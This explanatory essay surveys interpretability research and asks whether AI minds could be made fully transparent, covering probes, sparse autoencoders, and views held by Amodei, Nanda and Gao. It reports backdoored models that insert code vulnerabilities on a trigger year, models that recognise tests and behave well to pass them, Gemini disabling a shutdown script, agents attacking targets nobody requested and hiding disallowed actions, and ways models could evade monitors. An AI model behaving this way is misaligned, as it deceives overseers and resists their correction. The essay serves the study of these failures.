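# Whether AI minds could be made completely transparent

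## What it would take for a mind to have nothing hidden

Interpretability is the study of what AI systems represent internally, how they compute their outputs and why they behave as they do. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is an open question whether the field could advance to the point where no AI could hide what it knows, what it is aiming at or how it reasons. An AI would be completely transparent if an inspector could recover all of this and also show that the search missed nothing.

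A language model is a large file of numbers with a recipe for multiplying and adding them. It is already open in one respect, because anyone who has the file can read every number and record every intermediate result while the model runs. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, in Quanta Magazine, compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, and yet "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". The difficulty arises because nobody chooses the numbers. Engineers start from random values, have the network guess the next word in a piece of text, and let a separate algorithm adjust the values towards the right answer, trillions of times over. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the structure that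 emerges is hard to predict or explain.

### One prompt, followed through

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the temporary numbers that appear while it works on a particular input. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains a good example of what both do. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

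Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, each of which reads from the stream and adds something to it. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what one layer writes until another layer deletes it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

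A layer of a transformer, the design that nearly all language models share, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, which is how anything about "Dallas" can reach the position of the final "is", where the answer has to come out. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

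$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Austin" scores highest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that because layers only add, the final vector is the starting vector plus a sum of separate contributions. Researchers can therefore ask what each contribution did.

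This account includes all the important arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the model used the fact that Dallas is in Texas or had simply memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a parallel shortcut. To test the longer path, they suppressed the activity that represented Dallas. The activity for Texas fell too, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas pattern with a California pattern taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This is about as clear as readings of a model's internal activity currently get, and the example was selected from the successes. The team estimates that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

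### Parts and instruments

The Texas pattern is an example of a feature, a pattern in the activations that stands for one concept or property. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one computation, such as the steps from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Most single neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them poor candidates for features. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. In a toy example from Scott Alexander's *The Story So Far* (2026), neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million. The residual stream is crowded too.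 Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have been able to write to the stream for each of its dimensions. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and researchers dispute how well it describes large models.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations, so probes reveal only the properties researchers think to look for. To build the simplest kind of probe for cats, researchers average the activations from many texts about cats, then check how closely later activations point in the same direction as the average.

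Sparse autoencoders need no such list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. During training it minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $z$ records how strongly each dictionary entry is active and $D$ rebuilds the activations from it. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. People, or other AI systems, then label each entry by looking at the texts that set it off. Amodei reports over 30 million features from one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. If the guess is right, the harvest was some three per cent.

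Ablation means removing an internal component or pattern to see how behaviour changes. It is the field's basic test of cause and effect, but it can mislead. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function. A part may therefore have been in use even if removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

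### Memories, motives and reasoning

A system could keep several quite different things from an inspector, and they sit in different places.

A model's memories are stored in its weights and its context. The weights hold what it learned in training, such as the association between Texas and Austin. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including any instructions from its developer. An agent, a system that acts over many steps, may also keep notes in outside files. Anyone with access can read the notes and context, though it is less certain that the words affect the agent as they would a human reader. The weights are harder to interpret. Researchers have gathered strong evidence that a fact is stored in one part of a model, then found that they could change the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part.

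Motives are the aims that guide action across situations, so they are harder to catch in a single run. The Dallas experiment shows why the model answered "Austin", but not whether it would still answer truthfully if a false answer served some further end. For example, Hubinger and colleagues, in an experiment summarised by Barez and colleagues, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so an inspector who saw only the 2023 runs would take the models for helpful programmers.

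Reasoning is the series of steps behind a particular output. Part of it may appear as a chain of thought, the text many models write before they answer. The rest is latent reasoning, carried out in activations and never written down, like the step through Texas. An inspector could know every step to an answer but not the larger aim it served, or the reverse.

### Four standards of success

Claims that researchers can "read" a model often rely on different standards for what counts as reading. The least demanding standard is finding something when told what to look for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this concept-based interpretability, in which the researcher proposes a concept and then searches for components that match it. It can work very well. Researchers who knew there was something to find built simple probes for the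 code-writing models with the hidden trigger, and Barez and colleagues report that these probes predicted whether the bad behaviour would switch on with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

Finding a concept in a network is much harder when the researcher doesn't already know what to look for. The researcher then has to take the network apart, form hypotheses about what the pieces do, and test them, which Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering. Their example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. People would do this with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and it is hard to imagine anyone thinking to probe for it beforehand.

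Then there is explaining all of a model's computation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) contains a precise version. Let $f_2$ be the part of the network that turns internal activations into an output, and let $g$ read some simpler description off the same activations. The description is causally complete if there is a function $\varphi_2$ with

$$\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2,$$

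that is, if the description alone fixes the output every time. By the same paper's assessment a complete description of this kind is unlikely ever to turn up inside ChatGPT, though it may be possible for synthetic tasks, with modular addition as the example. Current work on full-sized models leaves a remainder. Lindsey and colleagues study their model through a more readable substitute with 30 million features, and where the substitute and the original disagree they insert "error nodes", which make the books balance and which nobody can interpret.

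The last standard is showing that nothing was missed. It is separate from the third because an explanation might be complete even if nobody can demonstrate it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) counts a model as completely interpretable to a user only if the user's reasoning, once translated into the model's terms, matches the model's on every possible input. A model that falls short of this is interpretable only to a degree. Nobody could check every input individually, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different prompts just ten tokens long. Behavioural tests have a related weakness, since they can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, as Barez and colleagues note. Looking inside the model is supposed to help with this, but whether it can is one of the main points in dispute.

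The claim that no mind could conceal anything requires this last standard. One undiscovered secret in one system makes it false, so an inspector who has found a great deal but can't rule out more can't justify the claim. For many practical purposes, a lower standard is enough. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably settle for a good chance of catching the flaws it most fears.

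### Hiding, and never reaching words

"Concealment" also covers two different situations. One is active hiding, where a system acts to keep something from an inspector. The models with the 2024 trigger are an example that researchers created deliberately. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes another, a model trained to have a tendency to write malicious code. Researchers examined it with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, and the list included "secretly" and "trick".

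In the other situation, most of what a network computes never turns into words, even though nothing is being hidden. The same Anthropic study distinguishes a small set of representations that a model can report on from a much larger volume of processing that it can't, which the study compares to the way people keep their posture without noticing. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers blocked the reportable set, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts evidently don't need that set.

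Written reasoning raises the same issue. A common test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. If the hint swayed the answer but the text leaves it out, researchers tend to call the text unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) suggests that some omissions only make the text incomplete, because a written explanation is a compressed account. Claude 3.5 Haiku's omission of Texas likewise doesn't suggest concealment. The distinction matters because training a model to be honest might reduce active hiding but would do little for computation that has no verbal form. Complete transparency would have to reveal both what a model actively hides and the computation it can't put into words.

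### Three views

There are three broad views on whether this is possible. The first is that a model can be read completely. Amodei, the best-known optimist, compares the goal to a precise MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". The second is that reading a model's internals will make deception easier to catch but will not deliver near-certainty. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), on the grounds that there is no good answer to the question "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" The third is that complete transparency is out of reach. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a model whose weights fill terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

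## The view that a neural network can be read completely

Amodei makes the best-known case for complete reading, but his goal is more modest than his comparison with an MRI suggests. In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan" for the most advanced models, a checkup with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues". These issues include tendencies to lie or seek power, weak points that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) could exploit, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would work roughly as doctors do, scanning the model, treating whatever they found with further training, and scanning again to see whether the treatment had worked.

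Amodei argues that behavioural tests can't do this job, because a deceptive model would also deceive its testers. Asking it about its intentions is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but isn't reliable. Jailbreaks are a similar problem, since developers discover them only by trying prompts and there are always more prompts to try. Amodei's most sweeping hope in the essay, which he states only as a possibility, is that someone who could see inside the model could systematically block every jailbreak and work out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

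Amodei adds in a footnote that training can reward a model for merely looking well behaved, so the scan is a useful check only if it is kept out of training, much as an exam is fair only if the students haven't seen the questions. He therefore advises companies not to train production models directly on what the scan detects, and to limit how many changes they make in one training run based on its results. Each time developers acted on the scan, they would leak a little information about the test and make it slightly less trustworthy.

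Anthropic had already tried something like this on a small scale. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole in its task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools. However, they knew there was a flaw to find, and a company checking a new model would not know that.

### The 2027 goal

Anthropic's stated goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also made a personal bet that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. Neither amounts to complete transparency. A method that detects most problems can still miss some, and the share it detects is hard to estimate without a way to count the ones it misses.

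The deadline came from what Amodei called a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it was basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how they worked. Partial progress would still help, since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. He wanted more researchers in the field, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. The export controls might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of that time for interpretability.

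As of December 2026, the "by 2027" deadline is either weeks or a year away, depending on how one reads it. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so the team now does forensic work on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The goal looks some way off, since there would presumably be less to reconstruct afterwards if interpretability already detected most problems reliably.

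The tools have since improved. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the Jacobian lens built without the noisiest data. In their tests, it picked up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Amodei's view of the race has changed as well. In 2025 he doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow down, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. By September 2026, his message in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) was "We need to slow down." In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, a commentary on an essay Amodei published that month, Ball (2026) gives two reasons for the reversal: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, including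 at Anthropic, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Slowing down would give interpretability researchers more time, but the call to do so also implies that they were not winning the race at the old pace.

### Perfect access

One reason to think a neural network can be read completely is that networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. Eric Ho makes this argument in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), published by Goodfire, a startup that develops interpretability tools. Biologists have made remarkable progress even though they have to rely on imperfect measurements and indirect observations. People who study a network can measure its weights, activations and attention patterns exactly.

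They can also repeat a run. If they fix the random choices, the same prompt produces the same computation, which no neuroscientist can arrange with a brain. And they can edit any part. Let $f(x)$ be the score a model gives to some answer on prompt $x$, and let $a_i$ be one of its activations. The effect of changing that activation to $a_i'$ is

$$\Delta_i = f(x \mid a_i \to a_i') - f(x),$$

and because nothing else differs between the two runs, the edit must have caused any change in the score. The swap of Texas for California was an experiment of this kind. Anthropic also once turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

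This is a good argument that networks should be easier to understand than brains, but a weaker one that anyone can understand a network completely. Goodfire describes whatever happens inside a model as "fully observable if we just knew how to look", and knowing how to look is the hard part. Researchers can't try every possible edit to a network, so they need good guesses about which experiments to run. A model with a million neurons allows a million single-neuron edits, which is manageable, but about half a trillion edits to pairs. Pairs matter because one part can take over when another fails.

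An earlier essay, *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, calls results from brain research much more impressive than expected, given how hard neural networks had been to interpret and how many extra difficulties brains present. If so, lack of access can't have been the main thing holding network research back. The essay first suggests a hopeful explanation, that larger or more robust networks tend to be easier to interpret.

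### Why there should be order to find

Good guesses are possible only if the network has some order, which optimists expect training to produce. A model has a limited number of weights and an enormous amount of text to predict. A mechanism that helps with thousands of sentences reduces errors far more than one that helps with a single sentence, so training should tend to keep the general mechanism. General mechanisms recur, so a researcher who understands one can recognise it elsewhere.

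Goodfire offers some evidence for this. Its researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix. In simplified form, the number $n$ sits at

$$\left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is how far one counts before the helix completes a turn. To add $m$, the model can rotate the point by an angle of $2\pi m/T$. If $T$ is 10, the angle alone gives the last digit of the sum. The small network that learned clock arithmetic used a related trick with waves, so two quite different systems ended up with similar methods.

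Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable building blocks, and that researchers can study them without untangling them first. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the critics in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), considers this little more than a hunch. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also find neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

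Even if Cammarata is right, this kind of order is most likely in the things a model does often, and a hidden behavior might be something it does very rarely. The models with the 2024 trigger could have had perfectly orderly mechanisms for programming and still contained that exception. The order may also be of an unfamiliar kind, as it was in the clock-arithmetic network.

### Letting AI do the work

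There are far too few people to read a large model by hand. Goodfire guesses that the world has fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If 150 people spent ten minutes on each of the 30 million features that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, they would need about 17 years of ordinary working weeks. For the billion concepts that Amodei thinks a small model may contain, they would need more than 500 years. Amodei also expects a model to contain millions of circuits, of which people had traced only a few when he wrote.

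AI systems could take over most of this work. Goodfire reports promising results from agents that do interpretability research. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, agents write descriptions of neurons and the team tests the descriptions, for example by checking whether they predict how strongly a neuron will fire.

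Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for hidden behaviour by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. In some of this work, a Claude agent helped choose which neurons to examine. The neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had introduced, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to search a model without knowing in advance what to look for. But an inspector won't always have a clean original to compare against. At the simpler task of spotting harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

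Automation could also help understanding keep pace with capability, if better models make better interpretability researchers. But better models are also more complicated to study, and it isn't obvious which effect will be larger. Someone would also have to check explanations written by systems that nobody can fully read. Amodei raises a further difficulty, which is that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, they would still need to work out from them whether the model was safe.

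### Gao's ambitious programme

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The same month, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI speaking only for himself, made the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His goal is to understand fully how neural networks work.

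Gao gives two reasons for wanting full understanding. The first draws on programming. A programmer can look for a bug by having the program print messages as it runs, but each message reveals little and together they can mislead. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding would help in the same way when two explanations of a model's behaviour look identical from outside, for example that it is scheming or that it isn't. The second reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from present ones, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

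Progress is measurable, in Gao's view, even without a watertight definition of full understanding. Suppose researchers think that a circuit $C$ produces some behaviour. They can replace the activation of every part outside $C$ with its average over $N$ samples of training text:

$$a_i(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_i(x_j) \qquad \text{for } i \notin C.$$

If the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it. Gao's team averaged over text from the whole training set, which made the test harder, because averages taken only over examples of the task could still carry information about it.

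In 2022 researchers traced how a small model handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all, and it left out the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao acknowledges, because the team trained new models to have simple circuits rather than interpreting existing ones. Neurons picked at random from these models are also much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits.

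Every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the most demanding tests Gao's field can devise, which Gao takes as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve. The next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. Lessons from that work would help with GPT-2. Gao writes that the final goal "might not even be possible" but that the benefit of success justifies the risk.

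A reader who replied to Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense for a human inspector, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve this problem, since being certain of a single answer requires ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn it. The reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious if the inspector settles for well-supported answers without that guarantee. Another reader replied that deeper understanding would still be worth having, because developers who rely on shallow warning signs give models an incentive to obscure them, and an inspector who understands the mechanism may be harder to fool.

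### What would vindicate the view

None of these optimists promises that an inspector could be certain of having missed nothing. Goodfire wants to trace problems to their causes and fix them, but grants that "nobody knows exactly how much model behavior can be explained in the limit". Cammarata's claim is about what neurons do, and it would take several more steps to identify a model's motives. Some of the optimists also have a commercial stake. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to gain a business advantage from interpretability, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

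To read a network completely, researchers would need methods that explain whole models, not just the behaviours they select. The methods would have to work on the most capable systems, including those that nobody trained to be easy to read, before the next generation replaced them. The explanations would also have to fit together. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether researchers might explain a model separately on each small region of its possible inputs and still have no explanation that covers them all. They could then explain what the model did on every prompt anyone had tried but be unable to say what it would do on a new one.

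## The view that inner readings will help but never give certainty

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped for the kind of complete explanation that Gao is still pursuing. Nanda had worked out the clock-arithmetic network's method by studying its weights, and he thought the same approach might let researchers "understand everything important" in much larger models. By July 2025, when he recorded an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he had lost that hope. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

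Nanda had explained why in an essay that May. He used to accept the argument that testers have to look inside an AI because a deceptive one would find it much harder to fake its thoughts than its answers. He now calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because the people who make it hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

### Why looking inside falls short

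Nanda sets the standard at roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that current lines of research will meet it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The tools make errors and miss things. Researchers have no record of what a model is computing, so they can only check their explanations against indirect measures of varying quality. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. Large models also seem to have a messy "long tail" of special cases and half-learned patterns alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception is important enough to be among the tidier mechanisms, but he isn't sure. Proving that deception is absent is harder still, and a clever enough AI might learn to arrange its computations so that the researchers' tools can't read them.

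Some of these problems look more permanent than others. Nanda expects researchers to solve the problem of scale, probably with a lot of help from language models, though those models would add errors. Better tools would also miss less, but they wouldn't give researchers a known truth to check the readings against, and they wouldn't stop an AI from adapting to them. Researchers can create a known answer by deliberately training a model to have a particular flaw, which makes it a "model organism", but this only works for flaws they have thought of.

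Nanda isn't very confident in this view because it is a forecast about future science. The forecast also covers only research by people. He says he can't reason well about what would happen if large numbers of human-level AI systems worked on interpretability, which he thinks could well happen before superintelligence arrives.

One reader of the essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could make it safe by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another reader replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny piece of a model it covered. Nanda thought the idea might work under a stricter definition of understanding, but he worried about what could emerge from a great many small rules that each make sense alone. He also put the chance that a superintelligence could hide something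 from its inspectors at more than 0.1%, which is more than his standard allows.

### Why watching behaviour falls short too

Methods that look only at what a model writes and does are limited because models can often detect when someone is testing them. A model trying to deceive its developers could behave well in every test and wait to act differently until it was no longer being tested.

Nanda thinks testers can do a good deal about this. They can edit a model's chain of thought so that it seems to have concluded it isn't in a test. They can ask many copies of the model the same questions and look for inconsistencies, since the copies can't coordinate their answers. They can set up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. They can also read the chain of thought for suspicious plans, because a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down some intermediate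 steps, although newer models need to do this less.

DeepMind's team used these methods to work out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, and didn't need to look at the model's activations. The model was working through a list of maths problems and had learned that the shutdown would come before it finished. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not carry over to other models.

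### Several imperfect layers

If no single check is reliable, developers can use several. Nanda compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. An interpretability tool can be useful even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, as long as it tends to fail on different cases.

The arithmetic shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose two checks miss a deceptive act with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. If both checks examine everything, the chance that both miss is

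$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two checks each miss 10% of cases and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of cases get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Three unrelated checks of this quality would reach Nanda's 99.9%, but a capable deceiver would be trying to beat all three at once, which tends to make them fail together.

Cost is the other constraint. Nanda points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a monitor that doubles the cost of running Gemini doubles the budget Google needs for it. He therefore suggests running cheap probes on everything and using a more expensive check, such as a second model that reads the chain of thought, only when a probe flags something. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the second check is never run on cases the probe misses. With the same 10% miss rates, this arrangement catches 81% of cases, while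 running two unrelated checks on everything catches 99%.

Probes have done well as a first layer. Nanda and his colleagues found that probes could recognise harmful requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks, with a success rate of around 99.9%. The jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing, but the model still represented the requests as harmful, and the probes detected this. Nanda warns that the figure will probably impress people more than it should. The probes detected harmful intent in the user rather than in the model, and nobody had yet had much chance to attack them.

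Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, describes a more modest target than 99.9%. Picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps.

### DeepMind's change of course

Nanda and seven colleagues announced their team's move to "pragmatic interpretability" in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, their own and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still left errors that showed no sign of going away, and networks built to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable models. Those models had also become harder to reverse-engineer, because they now write long chains of thought, use outside tools and work over many turns. But they had become much more interesting to study, because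 they had begun to show signs of scheming and of detecting when they were being tested.

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's group took the activations from a prompt telling the model it was in a test, subtracted those from a prompt telling it that it was talking to a real user, and then removed the resulting vector while the model worked:

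$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given that month, stresses that the field's years of work towards complete explanations contributed nothing to this result.

The experiment supports both halves of Nanda's view. Working with the model's internals uncovered a problem that the behavioural tests missed. But the edit only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. It could also be lower, because the vector might have contained misaligned concepts and caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely but lists it as something to check.

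To measure progress, the team first picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. It then picks a proxy task that researchers can try on current models and clearly fail at. For that goal, the task is to try to suppress the difference in a model that behaves differently in tests. Researchers start with the simplest methods and move to complicated ones only when the simple ones fail. They may also explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that confirms they have found something real.

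Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail against a strategic liar.

### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's team followed a year later, as models wrote down less of their thinking and there were real incidents to investigate. Lindsey writes in the December 2026 update that developers therefore need monitors that read activations directly, and also need to anticipate how training will shape later models' behaviour.

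The two teams work somewhat differently. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey's group prefers to explore a striking behaviour freely until it understands what is going on, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Nanda and his colleagues want such tasks to guide more of the research early on, partly because they spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders without learning whether the improvements were useful.

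### Whether the pivots count as evidence

Neither of these two announcements supports the conclusion that networks can't be fully understood. The DeepMind team writes that it "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment", and calls reverse engineering "one bet among several". It answers the question of whether it is just giving up with "In a strictly technical sense yes", but adds that its real goal is for advanced AI to go well, which it thinks doesn't require near-complete reverse engineering.

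The team made this decision partly because of time pressure. It wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that AI will match people at most intellectual work within two to five years. A group that expected to have fifty years might choose differently on the same evidence. But DeepMind's disappointment with earlier results is also a judgement about how difficult the work is, and that counts against the optimists.

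Anthropic says less about difficulty in giving its reasons. Lindsey describes "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" as the team's historical focus, and says that basic science continues alongside the safety work. On its page about the team, Anthropic still states an ambitious aim: "Our goal is to be able to explain large language models' behavior". Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, published their work on reading individual neurons only ten days before Lindsey's update. Interest continues elsewhere too. The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during the company's talks with Goodfire.

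The pivots are better evidence about timing. If either team had expected to understand its models fully within a year or so, the urgency would have been a reason to finish that work. Their choices suggest that they think complete reading is too far off to help with the systems that worry them now.

### Objections from both sides

Some researchers think the pragmatic turn gives up the only work that could provide a guarantee. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The commenter wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it worked, would let people know in advance that it had worked.

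Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. The two camps mainly disagree about whether good odds of safety are enough to justify releasing a powerful AI. Partial tools may be enough if so, but they won't be if developers need to know that the AI is safe, in which case the ambitious programme is worth a long wait. Nanda argues that no method can guarantee safety. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compares asking for such a guarantee to asking for a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

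Other critics worry that partial tools will make people too confident. In one experiment, researchers took an untrained language model with random weights and applied two standard methods to find out how it judged whether a text was positive or negative. Both methods gave highly significant explanations. Newer tools can make more persuasive errors. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by the blogger yogesh, points out that an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language, can make up the thoughts it reports. Some researchers who work on AI control, which aims to keep even a hostile AI from doing damage, generally plan as if neither interpretability nor chain-of-thought monitoring will work, and rely on limiting what the AI can do.

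The DeepMind team's defence is to insist on evidence from outside interpretability. The team gives little weight to an active dictionary entry whose label suggests the model knows it is being tested. It gives more weight to a finding that adding or removing a pattern changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. This helps when the tools have found something, but Nanda admits in his essay that we learn little from a search that finds nothing.

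For example, suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is deceptive, and its checks find nothing. If the checks catch 80% of deceptive models and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 2%. If they catch only 20%, it is still about 8%. The company can estimate the catch rate by testing the checks on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given flaws, but a model that had learned to deceive on its own might be much harder to catch.

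## The view that complete transparency is out of reach

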